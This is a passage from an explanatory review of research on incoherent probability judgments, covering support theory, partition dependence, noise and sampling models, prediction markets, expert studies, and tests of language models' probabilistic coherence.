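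For example, suppose two remote mountains differ in height. One group estimates the probability that the first is higher, and another group estimates the probability that the second is higher. People who know nothing about either mountain should answer 0.50. If they instead look for evidence supporting the statement they are given, find hardly any, and answer 0.43 on average, the two groups' averages add up to 0.86. They should add up to 1, because one of the mountains must be higher.

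The original support formula can't produce this total, however weak the evidence is. An answer of 0.43 to both questions would require each statement to have less support as the focal hypothesis than as the alternative. For example, support of 30 as the focal hypothesis and 40 as the alternative would give 30/70, or about 0.43. Support theory does not allow this, because it gives a description the same support in both roles.

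The discounting weight that Koehler and his colleagues introduced for the college majors cannot explain a total of 0.86 either, because that would need a weight of about 1.33, and the weight cannot exceed 1. Macchi and colleagues keep the idea that people judge probability by judging evidence, and attribute totals both above and below 1 partly to differences in how people gather supporting evidence. This explanation fits well with the experiment on college majors, in which the totals were higher for courses that gave people evidence for every major.

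### What separates a rise from a fall

The evidence that naming some of an event's parts lowers its estimated probability is strongest when the named examples are both atypical and weak. This finding holds for causes of death, pets and diseases, and other researchers have confirmed it. Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, both raised and lowered estimates with one type of question by changing how typical the named examples were. Whether typical examples raise an estimate or leave it unchanged is less certain, since they had no clear effect in the experiments by Hadjichristidis, Sloman and their colleagues.

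Strength is harder to separate from typicality, because atypical examples are often weak too. The best test is to use examples that are atypical but strong. Sloman and his colleagues found that these raise estimates, as their account predicts. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas found a partly similar pattern in time estimates. In *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, they asked 152 students how long it would take to format a document. Mentioning quick parts of the job, such as adding italics, lowered the estimates. Mentioning slow parts, such as inserting phonetic characters, gave the highest average, but it was not reliably higher than the average for the packed description. The lowering effect of weak examples therefore looks better supported than the raising effect of strong ones.

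Reasonable but indirect evidence suggests that the effect of unpacking depends on how readily the examples already come to mind. Unpacking has raised estimates when it plausibly reminded people of something, and Redden and Frederick found larger drops when it had little to add. But the students who memorized "tarantulas" or "horses" gave nearly the same estimates as everyone else, so recent exposure alone to an example does not change a judgment.

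The ease-of-reading explanation has narrower support, from the six studies by Redden and Frederick. Estimates did not change for typical examples, which suggests that ease of reading has little effect when descriptions are short. The explanation also predicts that estimates will fall whenever added detail makes a description harder to read, even if every example is typical and strong. Listing many familiar causes to be thorough could therefore lower the estimate, while adding a single plausible cause that people had overlooked could raise it.

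## How the number of listed options shifts probabilities toward equal shares

A question can also change an estimate by suggesting how many possibilities there are, even if it names no examples. Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, asked some people for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than any other day of the following week, and others for the probability that the hottest day of that week would be Sunday. The two questions mean the same thing, but University of Chicago undergraduates gave a median answer of 30% to the first and 15% to the second, according to Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*.

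The first wording suggests two options, that Sunday is the hottest day or that it isn't, while the second suggests seven, one for each day. Each list is a partition, a way of dividing all the possibilities into mutually exclusive options. Partition dependence is the tendency for judged probabilities to change with the partition a question presents. Fox and Rottenstreich explain it by a pull toward the ignorance prior, the equal share of 1/n that someone who knew nothing else would give each of n options. For Sunday, the equal share is 50% with two options and about 14% with seven.

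Equal shares make sense if a person has no way to tell the options apart. But "some other day" covers six days and "Sunday" covers only one, so someone who knew nothing about the weather should answer 1/7 to both questions.

Fox and Rottenstreich tested whether the second wording simply attracts lower answers, whatever the number of options, by asking whether the hottest day would fall on a weekday or at the weekend. Equal shares give weekdays 50% when there are two options and 5/7, or 71%, when the options are the seven days. This time the seven-day wording drew higher answers, averaging 72% compared with 61% for the two-option wording, as Ding and Feldman (2025) note in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, a replication with 603 Americans recruited online.

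The table compares median answers in the two studies. The first figure in each pair is for the two-option wording. In the last question, a company plans to make offers to 10 of its 100 applicants, and participants read part of a recommendation letter for one applicant.

| Question | Equal shares | Medians in 2003 | Medians in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Sunday be the hottest day? | 50%, 14% | 30%, 15% | 24%, 15% |
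| Will the hottest day be a weekday? | 50%, 71% | 69%, 71% | 60%, 71% |
| Will this applicant get an offer? | 50%, 10% | 40%, 23% | 70%, 50% |

Ding and Feldman found the effect again in 2025, though it was mostly smaller. One reason may be that many people counted the days without prompting: a third of those who read the two-option wording about Sunday still answered within five points of 1/7. Ding and Feldman found no reliable effect when they asked whether IBM would perform best of the 30 Dow Jones stocks that day, or when they offered a choice between a certain $10 and a bet paying $50 if IBM did best. In 2003, 23% of people took that bet under the two-option wording and 11% under the other wording. In 2025 the figures were 21% and 24%, although this time the money was imaginary. Ding and Feldman call their replication mostly successful, while FORRT, a group that catalogs replications,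 codes the outcome as mixed.

### A weighted average

A simple formula describes the pull toward equal shares:

judged probability = w(1/n) + (1 − w)p

Here p is the probability that the person's evidence suggests, n is the number of options, and w, which is between 0 and 1, is the weight on the equal share. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* (Clemen and Ulu, 2008) proposes a model of this kind, which mixes support for an event with a belief that all the listed options are equally likely.

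Suppose a company is choosing among five cities for its new office, and a person's evidence suggests a 10% chance that it will choose Leeds. Suppose also that w, the weight the person gives to equal shares, is 0.4. If the options are Leeds and elsewhere, the person answers 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. If the question lists all five cities, the answer is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.14. The first estimate is nearly twice the second, even though the evidence is the same.

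Listing more options can move the answer further from what the evidence suggests. If the evidence had supported 60% for Leeds, the answers would have been 56% with two options and 44% with five. The shift toward equal shares raises the answer for an option whose probability is below the equal share and lowers it for one above.

The estimate for an event listed as several options shifts toward the sum of those options' equal shares. In the original example, "elsewhere" should get 90%, but it gets 74% as one of two options and 86% in total when split into four cities with a number each. The answers within each version add up to 100%, so checking one person's answers to one version would not reveal a problem.

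### People who know the methods or the subject

Decision analysts often list ranges for an unknown quantity and ask an expert for the probability of each. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, report five studies of how the choice of list affects the answers. They propose that people start by giving each listed option an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know.

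In one study, Fox, Bardolet and Lieb asked members of the Decision Analysis Society, who are academics and practitioners in the field, to estimate probabilities for how many members the society would have in five years. One group was given four ranges up to 1,000 members and one range above that, while the other was given one range up to 1,000 and four above. The median probability of more than 1,000 members was 12% in the first group and 27% in the second, summed over the four ranges.

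The equal share for "more than 1,000" was 20% in the first group and 80% in the second. If both groups had the same evidence, w is the gap between the median answers divided by the gap between the equal shares: (0.27 − 0.12)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.25. The formula then gives p as about 9%, so the second group's median answer was roughly three times the probability its evidence suggested.

Another study tested whether knowledge of the subject helps. MBA students who had already studied probability and decision trees estimated where two stock indexes, the American NASDAQ and Jakarta's JSX, would close at the end of the year. For one index, "4,000 or below" was a single range out of four. For the other, three of the four ranges together covered 4,000 or below. The last digit of each student's telephone number decided which index went with which list, so the ranges gave no hint about where either index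 would close.

The students rated their knowledge of the JSX at a median of 0 out of 10. Their median probability that it would close at 4,000 or below was 25% when the list covered those values with one range and 75% when it split them into three. These are exactly the equal shares, so w is 1. For the NASDAQ, where the median knowledge rating was 7, the probabilities were 25% and 50%, so w is 0.5. The weight was half as large with more knowledge, but changing the list still doubled the estimate. Each weight comes from two medians, and a formula with two unknowns can fit almost any two numbers, so the weights measure the size of the effect but don't test the formula.

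The MBA students already had their own knowledge of the two indexes, so something else about the indexes could explain the difference. Kelly See, Fox and Rottenstreich controlled what people learned in *Between Ignorance and Truth* (2006), which Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe from an earlier draft. Participants watched objects flash on a computer screen. Each object was a triangle, circle, square or diamond, and was either gray or black. Participants then estimated how often each kind had appeared. Their estimates leaned toward 1/4 for each shape and 1/2 for each color, although shape and color described the same objects. This tendency was weaker when the training showed the objects more slowly and more often. Learning therefore reduces the effect, but participants leaned toward equal shares even though they had just seen the evidence themselves.

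When experts fill in a survey on their own, their answers to earlier questions can also bias their later ones. In *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016) extended the formula to give some weight to these earlier answers as well as to the equal share, and fitted it to two sets of experts' answers. The amount of bias depended on the order of the questions and whether they appeared on the same page, and some bias remained even with a careful questionnaire.

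Asking for a range of probabilities doesn't remove the effect either. In the two studies of *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people's lower and upper probabilities depended on how the possibilities were divided into options, even though someone who knows nothing about the options could honestly answer "between 0 and 100%" however many there are.

People also count options when they judge conditional probabilities. In *Partition-Edit-Count*, Fox and Levav (2004) propose that people divide the possibilities into options, remove those that the new information rules out, and count what is left. Suppose a family has two children, at least one of them a girl. Someone who thinks of three options (two girls, two boys, one of each) removes "two boys" and gives two girls a probability of 1/2. If boys and girls are equally common, the correct answer is 1/3, because "one of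 each" is twice as likely as "two girls", since the girl can be either the older or the younger child. Fox and Levav found that small changes in wording and in how events were grouped altered people's answers. Such counting could affect estimates for a chain of premises about AI, since each step after the first requires a conditional probability and usually has just two options.

### Prices after trading

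Economists often expect markets to correct individual errors, because traders who notice a mispriced bet can profit from it. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) looked for partition dependence in prediction markets, where people trade bets on future events and the price of a bet can be read as a probability.

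In a laboratory experiment, 192 people traded bets on finance, sports and the weather. The researchers divided the possible values of each quantity into four ranges, then merged the lowest two for one group of traders and the highest two for another, leaving each group with three options. The upper half of the values made up two of the first group's options and one of the second group's.

In a market on the temperature in Münster, traders who had "above 20 degrees Celsius" as a single option priced it at 0.707. Traders who had it split into two options priced 20 to 23.9 degrees at 0.354 and higher temperatures at 0.496, a total of 0.850. These figures are averages of the last three prices, as reported by The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarizes research for reporters.

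Across all the markets, the average gap in final prices was about 27 percentage points for finance, 23 for sports and 15 for weather. If traders had relied on equal shares alone, the gap would have been 33 points, the difference between 2/3 and 1/3. The same calculation as before gives a w of about 0.80 for finance, 0.69 for sports and 0.45 for weather, so roughly 45% to 80% of the largest effect the formula allows remained when trading ended. The final prices alone do not show how much of the effect trading had already removed.

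Trading across the two groups might have closed the gap, but the experiment kept them separate. Anyone able to trade in both could have bought "above 20 degrees" at 0.707, sold its two halves for a combined 0.850, and profited whatever the weather. The result applies to markets in which everyone sees the same list, as in most prediction markets.

In a second experiment, which lasted several weeks, 456 players bet on how many games four basketball teams would win in the NBA playoffs and how many goals four soccer teams would score in the World Cup. The players' own probability estimates for a set of outcomes were higher when the outcomes were listed as separate options than when they were merged, by a median of 20 points for basketball and 15 for soccer.

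Sonnemann and his colleagues also examined existing markets. In 153 markets on economic statistics, whose traders Caltech describes as well informed and employed at major financial institutions, prices predicted the statistics adequately but leaned toward equal probabilities. In nine years of horse-racing data, bettors gave long shots higher probabilities in races with fewer horses. This fits the formula, because a long shot's equal share is 20% in a field of five but only about 8% in a field of twelve. Small and large races may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than the experimental evidence. Sonnemann and his colleagues accept that a specialized theory might explain any one of their four studies, but argue that only partition dependence explains them all.

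### Where equal shares and support theory disagree

Both accounts predict that people will give an event more probability if they judge its parts separately. Support theory attributes the increase to perceived evidence, whereas the equal-share account attributes it to people giving each option some probability merely because it is listed.

Fox and Clemen used a question about business schools to separate the two explanations. They asked for the probability that a school other than Wharton would be first in the next *Business Week* ranking. Naming Chicago, Harvard, Kellogg and Stanford within that one question, followed by "another school", did not raise the estimate, but listing each school as a separate option with its own probability did. The equal-share formula predicts both results, because only the second change adds options. Support theory can also explain them if the schools were so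 obvious that naming them added no support, and if judging them one at a time added some. But it doesn't predict how much separate judgments should raise the estimate. The Jakarta result is harder to explain with support theory, because the answers matched the equal shares exactly even though three ranges of an unfamiliar index bring nothing new to mind.

The predictions also differ for an option with almost no evidence in its favor. Under support theory, adding it to a list of four should hardly change the other options' probabilities. Under the formula, with w at 0.4, it would get about 8%, and the other four would lose that much in total.

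The experiment on college majors favors support theory. Each question there set one major against all the others, so the equal share was always 1/2. If the p values for the four majors add up to 1, the formula gives a total of 4 × w/2 + (1 − w), or 1 + w. This is above 100%, as observed, but it is the same for every course unless w changes. The observed totals were higher for statistics, which seemed relevant to all four majors, than for physics. If relevant evidence had made people rely less on equal shares, the totals for statistics would have been lower.

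The two accounts can be combined. In *Framing Contingencies*, Ahn and Ergin (2007) model a decision maker whose beliefs depend on weights attached to the events a description lists, and an event's weight need not equal the sum of its parts' weights. Suppose each listed option gets a support of 1 for being on the list, plus 10p, where p is the probability the evidence suggests. With n options, the judged probability is (1 + 10p)/(n + 10). This is the weighted formula with w = n/(n + 10), which is about 0.17 for two options and 0.33 for five, so a longer list strengthens the pull toward equal shares.

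The fault tree for a car that will not start suggests that both processes matter. In the full tree, four of the seven branches were "all other problems" and the three that Fischhoff and his colleagues later removed, so their combined equal share was 57%. In the shorter tree, "all other problems" had to cover the same causes as one of four branches, with an equal share of 25%. The equal share for these causes fell by 32 points, while people's estimates fell by 33. Equal shares alone could explain this only if w were slightly above 1, which is impossible. If w were 1, people would also have put 25% on each branch of the shorter tree, but they put 43% on the battery and 14% on "all other problems". Equal shares may account for part of the drop, as Fox and Clemen argue, but not for all of it.

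## Explanations from noise and sampling, tested on people and language models

Support theory attributes incoherent probabilities to the parts a question names, while the equal-share formula attributes them to the number of options it lists. Random error in people's judgments could produce some of the same totals however the question is worded. Bearden, Fox and Wallsten (2008) compared this kind of explanation with support theory in *Contrasting stochastic and support theory accounts of subadditivity*. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2014) propose a particularly simple version, in which people follow probability theory but make random mistakes when they consult their memories.

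### Misread memories

Suppose someone estimates how often it rains by recalling past days and counting the rainy ones. Costello and Watts assume that the person misreads each remembered day with a small chance, d, and so counts a rainy day as dry or a dry day as rainy. If it rained on a share p of the days, the person counts (1 − d)p correctly and adds d(1 − p) by mistake. The average estimate is the sum of the two:

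(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

If a person remembers 100 days, 30 of them rainy, and misreads each day with probability d = 0.05, they will on average recognize 28.5 of the rainy days and mistake 3.5 of the 70 dry days for rainy ones. Their estimate is then 32% instead of 30%, because there are more dry days to misread than rainy ones. Above 50%, the estimate is too low instead, so 70% becomes 68%.

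Splitting an event adds to the error. Each of n mutually exclusive parts brings its own d, so the average estimates for the parts add up to (1 − 2d)p + nd. The estimate for the whole contains only one d, so the sum of the parts exceeds it by

(n − 1)d

If the 30% event has parts with probabilities of 15%, 10% and 5%, the average estimates are 18.5%, 14% and 9.5%. These add up to 42%, which is 10 points (2 × 0.05) more than the 32% for the whole. With ten parts, the gap would be 45 points.

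An event and its complement (the event not happening) still add up to 1, because one estimate is too high by as much as the other is too low:

[(1 − 2d)p + d] + [(1 − 2d)(1 − p) + d] = 1

With d at 0.05, rain gets 32% and no rain gets 68%, which add up to 100%. Noise can therefore explain both why the medical students' estimates for survival and death were nearly complementary and why the physicians' estimates showed an excess when the possibilities were divided more finely. For the question about natural deaths, in which three parts totaled 15 points more than the whole, d would have to be 0.075.

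The same noise can produce conjunction fallacies. In this model, "A and B" never has a higher average estimate than A, but individual estimates scatter around their averages, so people sometimes rate "A and B" as more likely than A. This happens most often when the two probabilities are close, but never more than half the time. The error rate in the Linda problem exceeded that limit, even after Tversky and Kahneman clarified the wording. Costello and Watts attribute the highest rates to misunderstandings, and point to experiments with bets or clearer options in which the rate was between 10% and 50%. They acknowledge that the limit depends on the unrealistic assumption that people misread "and" statements exactly as often as single events.

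### Errors that cancel

Costello and Watts tested their model with a rule of probability that holds for any two events:

P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B)

If noise adds one d to every estimate, each side contains two d's, which cancel. The two sides should then be equal on average, even if people commit many fallacies.

In an earlier experiment, 83 people estimated these probabilities for 12 pairs of weather events in Ireland, such as "cloudy" and "cold". They rated the "and" statement as more likely than one of its parts in 49% of cases. Yet the two sides of the equation differed by an average of only 0.66 points on a 100-point scale.

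A second experiment, with 66 students, included combinations in which one d should be left over. For example, "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy" together make up "cold", but the estimates for the two parts contain two errors and the estimate for the whole contains one. The average excess for four such combinations was between 22.5 and 26.5 points. For two combinations that should have left two errors over, it was about twice as much, at 48.7 and 52.7 points. These results suggest that d is about 0.25. With that much noise, an event with a true probability of 10% would get an average estimate of 30%.

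A rule of thumb that Costello and Watts discuss can produce errors that cancel, although they argue that people who relied on rules of thumb would have no reason to make such errors. The rule sets the probability of "A and B" to a weighted average of the two parts, with more weight on the less likely one. For "A or B", it puts more weight on the more likely one. With parts at 0.2 and 0.6 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, "A and B" gets 0.32 and "A or B" gets 0.48. These add up to 0.80, as the parts do, even though giving "A and B" a probability of 0.32 is a fallacy, because it can't be more likely than the part at 0.2.

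The leftover errors are not decisive either. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) point out in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* that someone who answered 50% to every question would show a similar pattern. Real participants vary their answers, but any strong tendency to answer near the middle of the scale would help produce this pattern.

*Are People Naïve Probability Theorists?* reports a more direct comparison between noise and weighted averaging. Where the two accounts made different predictions, the results fit the noise account better, and people committed more fallacies when the order of the questions made their judgments noisier. This is good evidence that noise contributes to fallacies, but the comparison did not include support theory.

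### Judging from a small sample

Incoherence can also arise without any misreading if people recall only a few cases and allow for the fact that a small sample may mislead them. This is the idea behind the Bayesian sampler, a model that Jian-Qiao Zhu and other researchers proposed in 2020. If a person recalls N cases and x of them show the event, the estimate is

(x + β)/(N + 2β)

The positive constant β sets how strongly the person leans toward one half before recalling anything. If β is 0.5, someone who recalls nine days, none of them rainy, answers 5% instead of 0%. This is sensible, since nine dry days do not show that rain is impossible.

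On average, x is N times p, so the average estimate with these numbers is 0.9p + 0.05, the same as in the noise model when d is 0.05. The average estimates for an event's n parts therefore again add up to (n − 1) × 0.05 more than the average estimate for the whole, and those for an event and its complement add up to 1. The equal-share formula also gives 0.9p + 0.05 when a question has two options and w is 0.10.

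The accounts make different predictions when a question lists more options. The equal share for each option falls, but estimates are still pulled toward 1/2 by noise and the sampler. Neither explains why the seven-day wording of the question about the hottest day halved the median answer for Sunday.

Noise and the Bayesian sampler can differ in how much a person's answers to a repeated question vary. In the simple noise model, the spread is the same for every probability, while in the sampler it is widest near 50%. With nine cases and a β of 0.5, the sampler's standard deviation is 15 points at a probability of 50% and 6.5 points at 5%. Zhu and Griffiths report that people's repeated judgments vary most near 50%. This fits the sampler better, although a noise model in which people also recall only a few cases would produce a similar peak.

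A rival "quantum" model has outperformed the Bayesian sampler in at least one large comparison. Shortly before the 2020 presidential election, Huang and colleagues asked 1,451 Americans for 78 probabilities each about which candidate would win which states. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) reports that the quantum model consistently predicted the answers better. Such models use mathematics from quantum theory to describe how thinking about one question changes a person's answer to the next. They are not theories about physics in the brain.

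Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman's account also relies on small samples, but of hypotheses instead of remembered cases. A person asked about death from disease cannot consider every disease, so they think of a few, and each one tends to lead to others like it. They start from any examples in the question. "Heart attack" may lead to stroke and other common causes of death, so the person thinks of many likely causes and gives a higher estimate. "Cirrhosis" may lead to other liver diseases, and the estimate falls because the person stops before reaching cancer.

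This gives one mechanism for effects in both directions, which neither support theory nor noise provides. It also implies that the examples should matter less the longer a person thinks, because any starting point would eventually lead to the same full set of diseases.

### What noise leaves unexplained

Several classic experiments can test the noise model, because it predicts how large the excess should be. In the telephone-digit experiment, estimates for zero through nine children added up to 199%. If those ten family sizes cover nearly all couples, the model's total is 1 + 8d, so d must be about 0.124. The model then predicts that estimates for the six largest sizes should total at least 6d, or about 74%, even if no couple had four or more children, but they totaled 54%. It predicts at most 125% for the four smallest sizes, which totaled 145%. A constant rate of noise therefore adds too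 much to the rare family sizes and too little to the common ones.

The experiment on college majors is a problem for the noise model for the same reason. Support theory predicts higher totals for statistics than for physics, but the noise model's total for four majors is 1 + 2d for every course. The noise model could match that difference only if people misread their memories more often when they had more evidence, which seems unlikely.

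Noise also doesn't easily explain the effect of naming examples within a single question. A longer description may make people's judgments noisier, but noise can only move an average toward 50%. In the pet experiment, mentioning horses lowered the average from above 50% to below it.

Noise is a plausible contributor to the excess when people judge the parts of an event separately, but a poor explanation for the effect of naming the parts. Some of the excess from separate questions would therefore probably remain even if the questions brought nothing new to mind. Costello and Watts restrict their model to unconditional probabilities, so (n − 1)d does not apply directly to a chain of premises, in which every step after the first is conditional.

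Support theory's formula assumes that a hypothesis has the same support whichever alternative it is compared with. If people judge one cyclist twice as likely to win as a second, and the second three times as likely as a third, the formula implies that they will judge the first six times as likely to win as the third. In *Comparability Effects in Probability Judgments*, people judged a cyclist's chances in a simulated race, and their answers systematically violated this assumption. This is evidence against the formula, but it doesn't show that noise caused the violations.

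Both accounts require the probabilities of complementary statements to total 1 on average, so the pairs that total less than 1 contradict them. Idson, Krantz, Osherson and Bonini revised support theory to allow for such pairs. In their model, people can process the evidence for a statement differently depending on whether they are asked about that statement or its alternative. This allows the unequal supports that the example of the two remote mountains required. Their experiments produced totals both above and below 1, and the revised equation predicted people's probabilities from their ratings of the evidence more accurately than the original did.

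### Language models and the rules of probability

Language models now forecast nearly as well as teams of professional forecasters, so the coherence of their probabilities matters in practice. In an early test, Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of LLaMA 2 about 24 pairs of events, half about English weather and half about politics and society. They checked the answers with equations like those of Costello and Watts. Like people's errors, the models' errors were close to zero when both sides of an equation had the same number of terms, and grew as the difference in the number of terms increased. The models' repeated answers also varied most near 50%.

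Larger models made smaller errors, but no model was fully coherent. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that learning to predict the next word leads a model to combine evidence with prior expectations, much as the Bayesian sampler does. They acknowledge that the models' answers do not clearly favor the sampler over the noise explanation.

More recent models are far more coherent. Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 the election questions from Huang and colleagues' study. They ran the model 553 times, each time with the age, sex, education and home state of one human participant. The table compares the results.

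| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" statements rated above at least one part | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "Or" statements rated below at least one part | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Average distance from 100% for two complementary outcomes | 24.8 points | 0.004 points |
| Average distance from 100% for four exhaustive outcomes | 125 points | 0.1 points |

The four outcomes were the possible combinations of winners in two states. Someone who answered 50% to all four questions would have been off by only 100 points. Simple noise and the Bayesian sampler both pull estimates toward 50%, so neither can easily explain an average error of 125 points.

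GPT-5's near-perfect totals may be partly due to the procedure. The model had access to its seven most recent answers, and the six questions about single states came first. When it estimated Trump's chance of winning Ohio, it could therefore often subtract the number it had just given Biden from 100%. By the time it reached most of the "and" questions, its answers about single states were no longer available, which could help explain why it still broke the conjunction rule in almost a fifth of cases. The 553 runs also came from one model with different instructions, so they are not comparable to 553 independent people.

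Other tests of the conjunction rule give very different results. In *OptimismBench* (2026), Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never broke the rule on the English questions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%. But a model that obeys this rule can still be incoherent in other ways. All five models failed between 28% and 33% of the items in another test, which checked whether their probabilities moved consistently in the right direction as the size of a cause changed.

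Familiarity with a famous problem can also make a model look better than it is. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a test of a model called Jev on a Linda-style problem about a person's occupation and membership of an activist group. Jev chose the correct statement in all 500 attempts at the original problem and the wrong one in all 500 attempts at an edited version. The order of the two answers never changed its choice. A perfect score on the original is therefore weak evidence of how such a model would handle a new question with the same logic.

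Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, wrote new problems to avoid this difficulty. In one, the models read about a keen birdwatcher and estimate how likely he is to drive a long-haul truck, and how likely he is to both drive one and belong to a birdwatching club. Jhang compared asking four related questions in separate conversations with asking them together. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, the estimate for the "and" statement was 2 to 3 points higher, relative to the estimate for its less likely part, when the questions were separate. The effect is small and does not mean that the models usually broke the rule. For Sonnet and one of the Flash settings, the "and" estimate stayed below the other on average.

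Jhang's preregistered study mainly tested whether asking a model for several estimates at once improves its answers. If people's errors are partly random, averaging several estimates should reduce the scatter, though it would not remove the pull toward 50% in the noise model. But estimates written in one response depend on one another, so they are not like separate samples.

In one part of the study, four compact or open-weight (publicly downloadable) models updated probabilities in problems with exact answers. Their average error was 5.1 points when they gave a single estimate, 7.8 points when they gave several, and 10.5 points when they also gave each estimate a weight. Averaging the same estimates with or without their weights made almost no difference, so the added error came from asking for weights, not from using them to combine the estimates. Asking the models to reason step by step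 reduced the error to 0.8 points.

For problems about the combined success rate of two groups, by contrast, weighted estimates had an average error of 2.1 points, compared with 7.9 for single answers, but one model accounted for most of that improvement. Asking for weights still increased the error, which was 0.1 points for several estimates without weights.

None of these experiments gives a model both a packed and an unpacked description of the same event, so they do not test the unpacking effect. The closest evidence comes from another part of Jhang's study, in which the same four models estimated the probabilities of three options that covered every possibility. When the models were asked about each option in a separate conversation, so that they could not see their other answers, the totals averaged 100.3%. People's total in the telephone experiment was almost twice as high. But the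 models could calculate exact answers to these problems, and totals that are too high and too low can average out to about 100%. A better test would use open questions about the future, separate conversations, and examples that vary in how typical they are.

The human experiments cannot replace a test on language models. *Humans and LLMs diverge on probabilistic inferences* (2026) compared eight reasoning models with 25 to 30 people on each of 210 everyday inferences, and the models consistently failed to reproduce the spread of human answers.

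Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) asked more than 20 language models and a matched group of people to make 11 kinds of judgment about an effect with two possible causes. Most of the models applied the stated rules more strictly than people, who seemed to allow for causes that the problem did not mention. If models treat open questions the same way, a model could give the branches of a fault tree probabilities that add up to exactly 100% and still put too little on "all other problems".

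## Studies of doctors, historians and other experts

Most people in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers with no special knowledge of the question, but estimates of AI risk often come from people who have studied the subject for years. These experts might resist the effect of splitting because they already have the main possibilities in mind. The garage mechanics and decision analysts give some reason to doubt this, since both groups' estimates changed with the list they were shown. Doctors are another good test because estimating probabilities for patients is part of their job.

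### Doctors

Redelmeier and colleagues described a patient to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford University. She was a 22-year-old actress who came to the emergency department after 12 hours of pain in the lower right of her abdomen, and her last period was four weeks earlier. Half the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb) and "none of the above". The other half's list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Everyone read that the patient had only one condition, so the probabilities should add up to 100%.

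"None of the above" on the short list covers the same conditions as the last four entries on the long one. The doctors gave it an average probability of 50%, but gave those four entries a total of 69%. Their average estimate for gastroenteritis fell from 31% on the short list to 16% on the long one. If the averages added up to 100%, their estimate for ectopic pregnancy fell only from 19% to 15%.

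Either memory or salience could explain the shift. Salience seems the more likely explanation for appendicitis, which is the textbook cause of pain in that part of the abdomen. The doctors may also have leaned toward an equal split, which would give each diagnosis 33% on the short list and 17% on the long one. The answers for gastroenteritis almost match those figures, but the estimate for ectopic pregnancy hardly changed, so a single weight on an equal split can't explain both.

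A second case used the heart attack patient whose chances of survival and death the medical students had judged coherently. He was a 67-year-old retired farmer with no serious complications. Fifty-two expert physicians at Tel Aviv University each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The averages were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. These add up to 164%, and the last two alone add up to 124%.

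Forgetting can't easily explain this result, because the outcomes were stretches of time and physicians don't need a reminder that a patient might live for five years. The physicians also probably didn't take the question as a hint, since they knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes. All four averages were higher than the frequencies in the medical literature, so in this case the estimates for the parts were too high.

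The total is also hard to explain by a constant pull toward 50%. In the noise model, four exhaustive outcomes add up to 1 + 2d, so a total of 164% requires d to be 0.32. No average could then fall below 32%, but two did. The equal-share formula has the same problem, because each question compared one outcome with all the others combined. Support theory allows some answers to be low even when the total is far above 100%. But only about 13 physicians judged each outcome, so the averages are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 134% to 194%. At 134%, the noise model's minimum would be 17%, and only the average for dying in hospital was below that.

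Redelmeier and his colleagues also tested whether naming more possible diagnoses affects treatment. They asked 148 medical students about a woman with lupus, an autoimmune disease, who had a fever and a headache. One version ended by noting that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". The other named sinusitis and four more serious conditions, such as an infection or bleeding inside the skull. The share of students who recommended a CAT scan of the head was 20% with the short version and 32% with the long one.

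A student might reasonably have read the list of serious conditions as a warning from the case's author. The heart attack experiment had a safeguard against such hints, but this one did not. This experiment shows that a list of diagnoses can change a medical decision, but not that the students who ordered more scans were reasoning badly.

### Historians and wars that did not happen

Unlike doctors, who can compare a patient with thousands of similar ones, experts on history and world politics often deal with events that happened only once. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), the psychologist Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow studied how such experts judge what might have happened instead. A covering law is a general theory that explains particular events, such as the theory that nuclear weapons deter war between the countries that have them.

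In one study, Tetlock and Lebow asked 64 experts about the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The experts judged how likely the crisis had been to end peacefully and how likely to end in violence. Some rated the violent endings as a whole, while others rated six subsets of them. In another study, they asked about the West's rise to world dominance and the alternatives to it.

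The researchers also measured the experts' need for closure, a preference for a definite answer over continued uncertainty. People with a high need for closure tend to settle on an explanation quickly and hold on to it. The probabilities for what happened and for the alternatives should add up to 1, and the table gives their sum.

| Study | Alternatives rated as a whole | Alternatives unpacked |
|---|---|---|
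| Missile crisis, experts with a low need for closure | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| Missile crisis, other experts | 1.04 | 1.18 |
| Rise of the West | 1.09 | 1.41 |

The sums in the first column of figures are slightly above the 1 that support theory predicts. Unpacking raised the sum by 0.26 for the experts with a low need for closure, 0.14 for the other experts on the crisis, and 0.32 in the study of the West. The effect was larger among the experts who were more comfortable with uncertainty. This makes sense if they were more willing to take each scenario seriously, because an expert who gives just 5% to each of six violent endings has given war a 30% chance, perhaps without meaning to.

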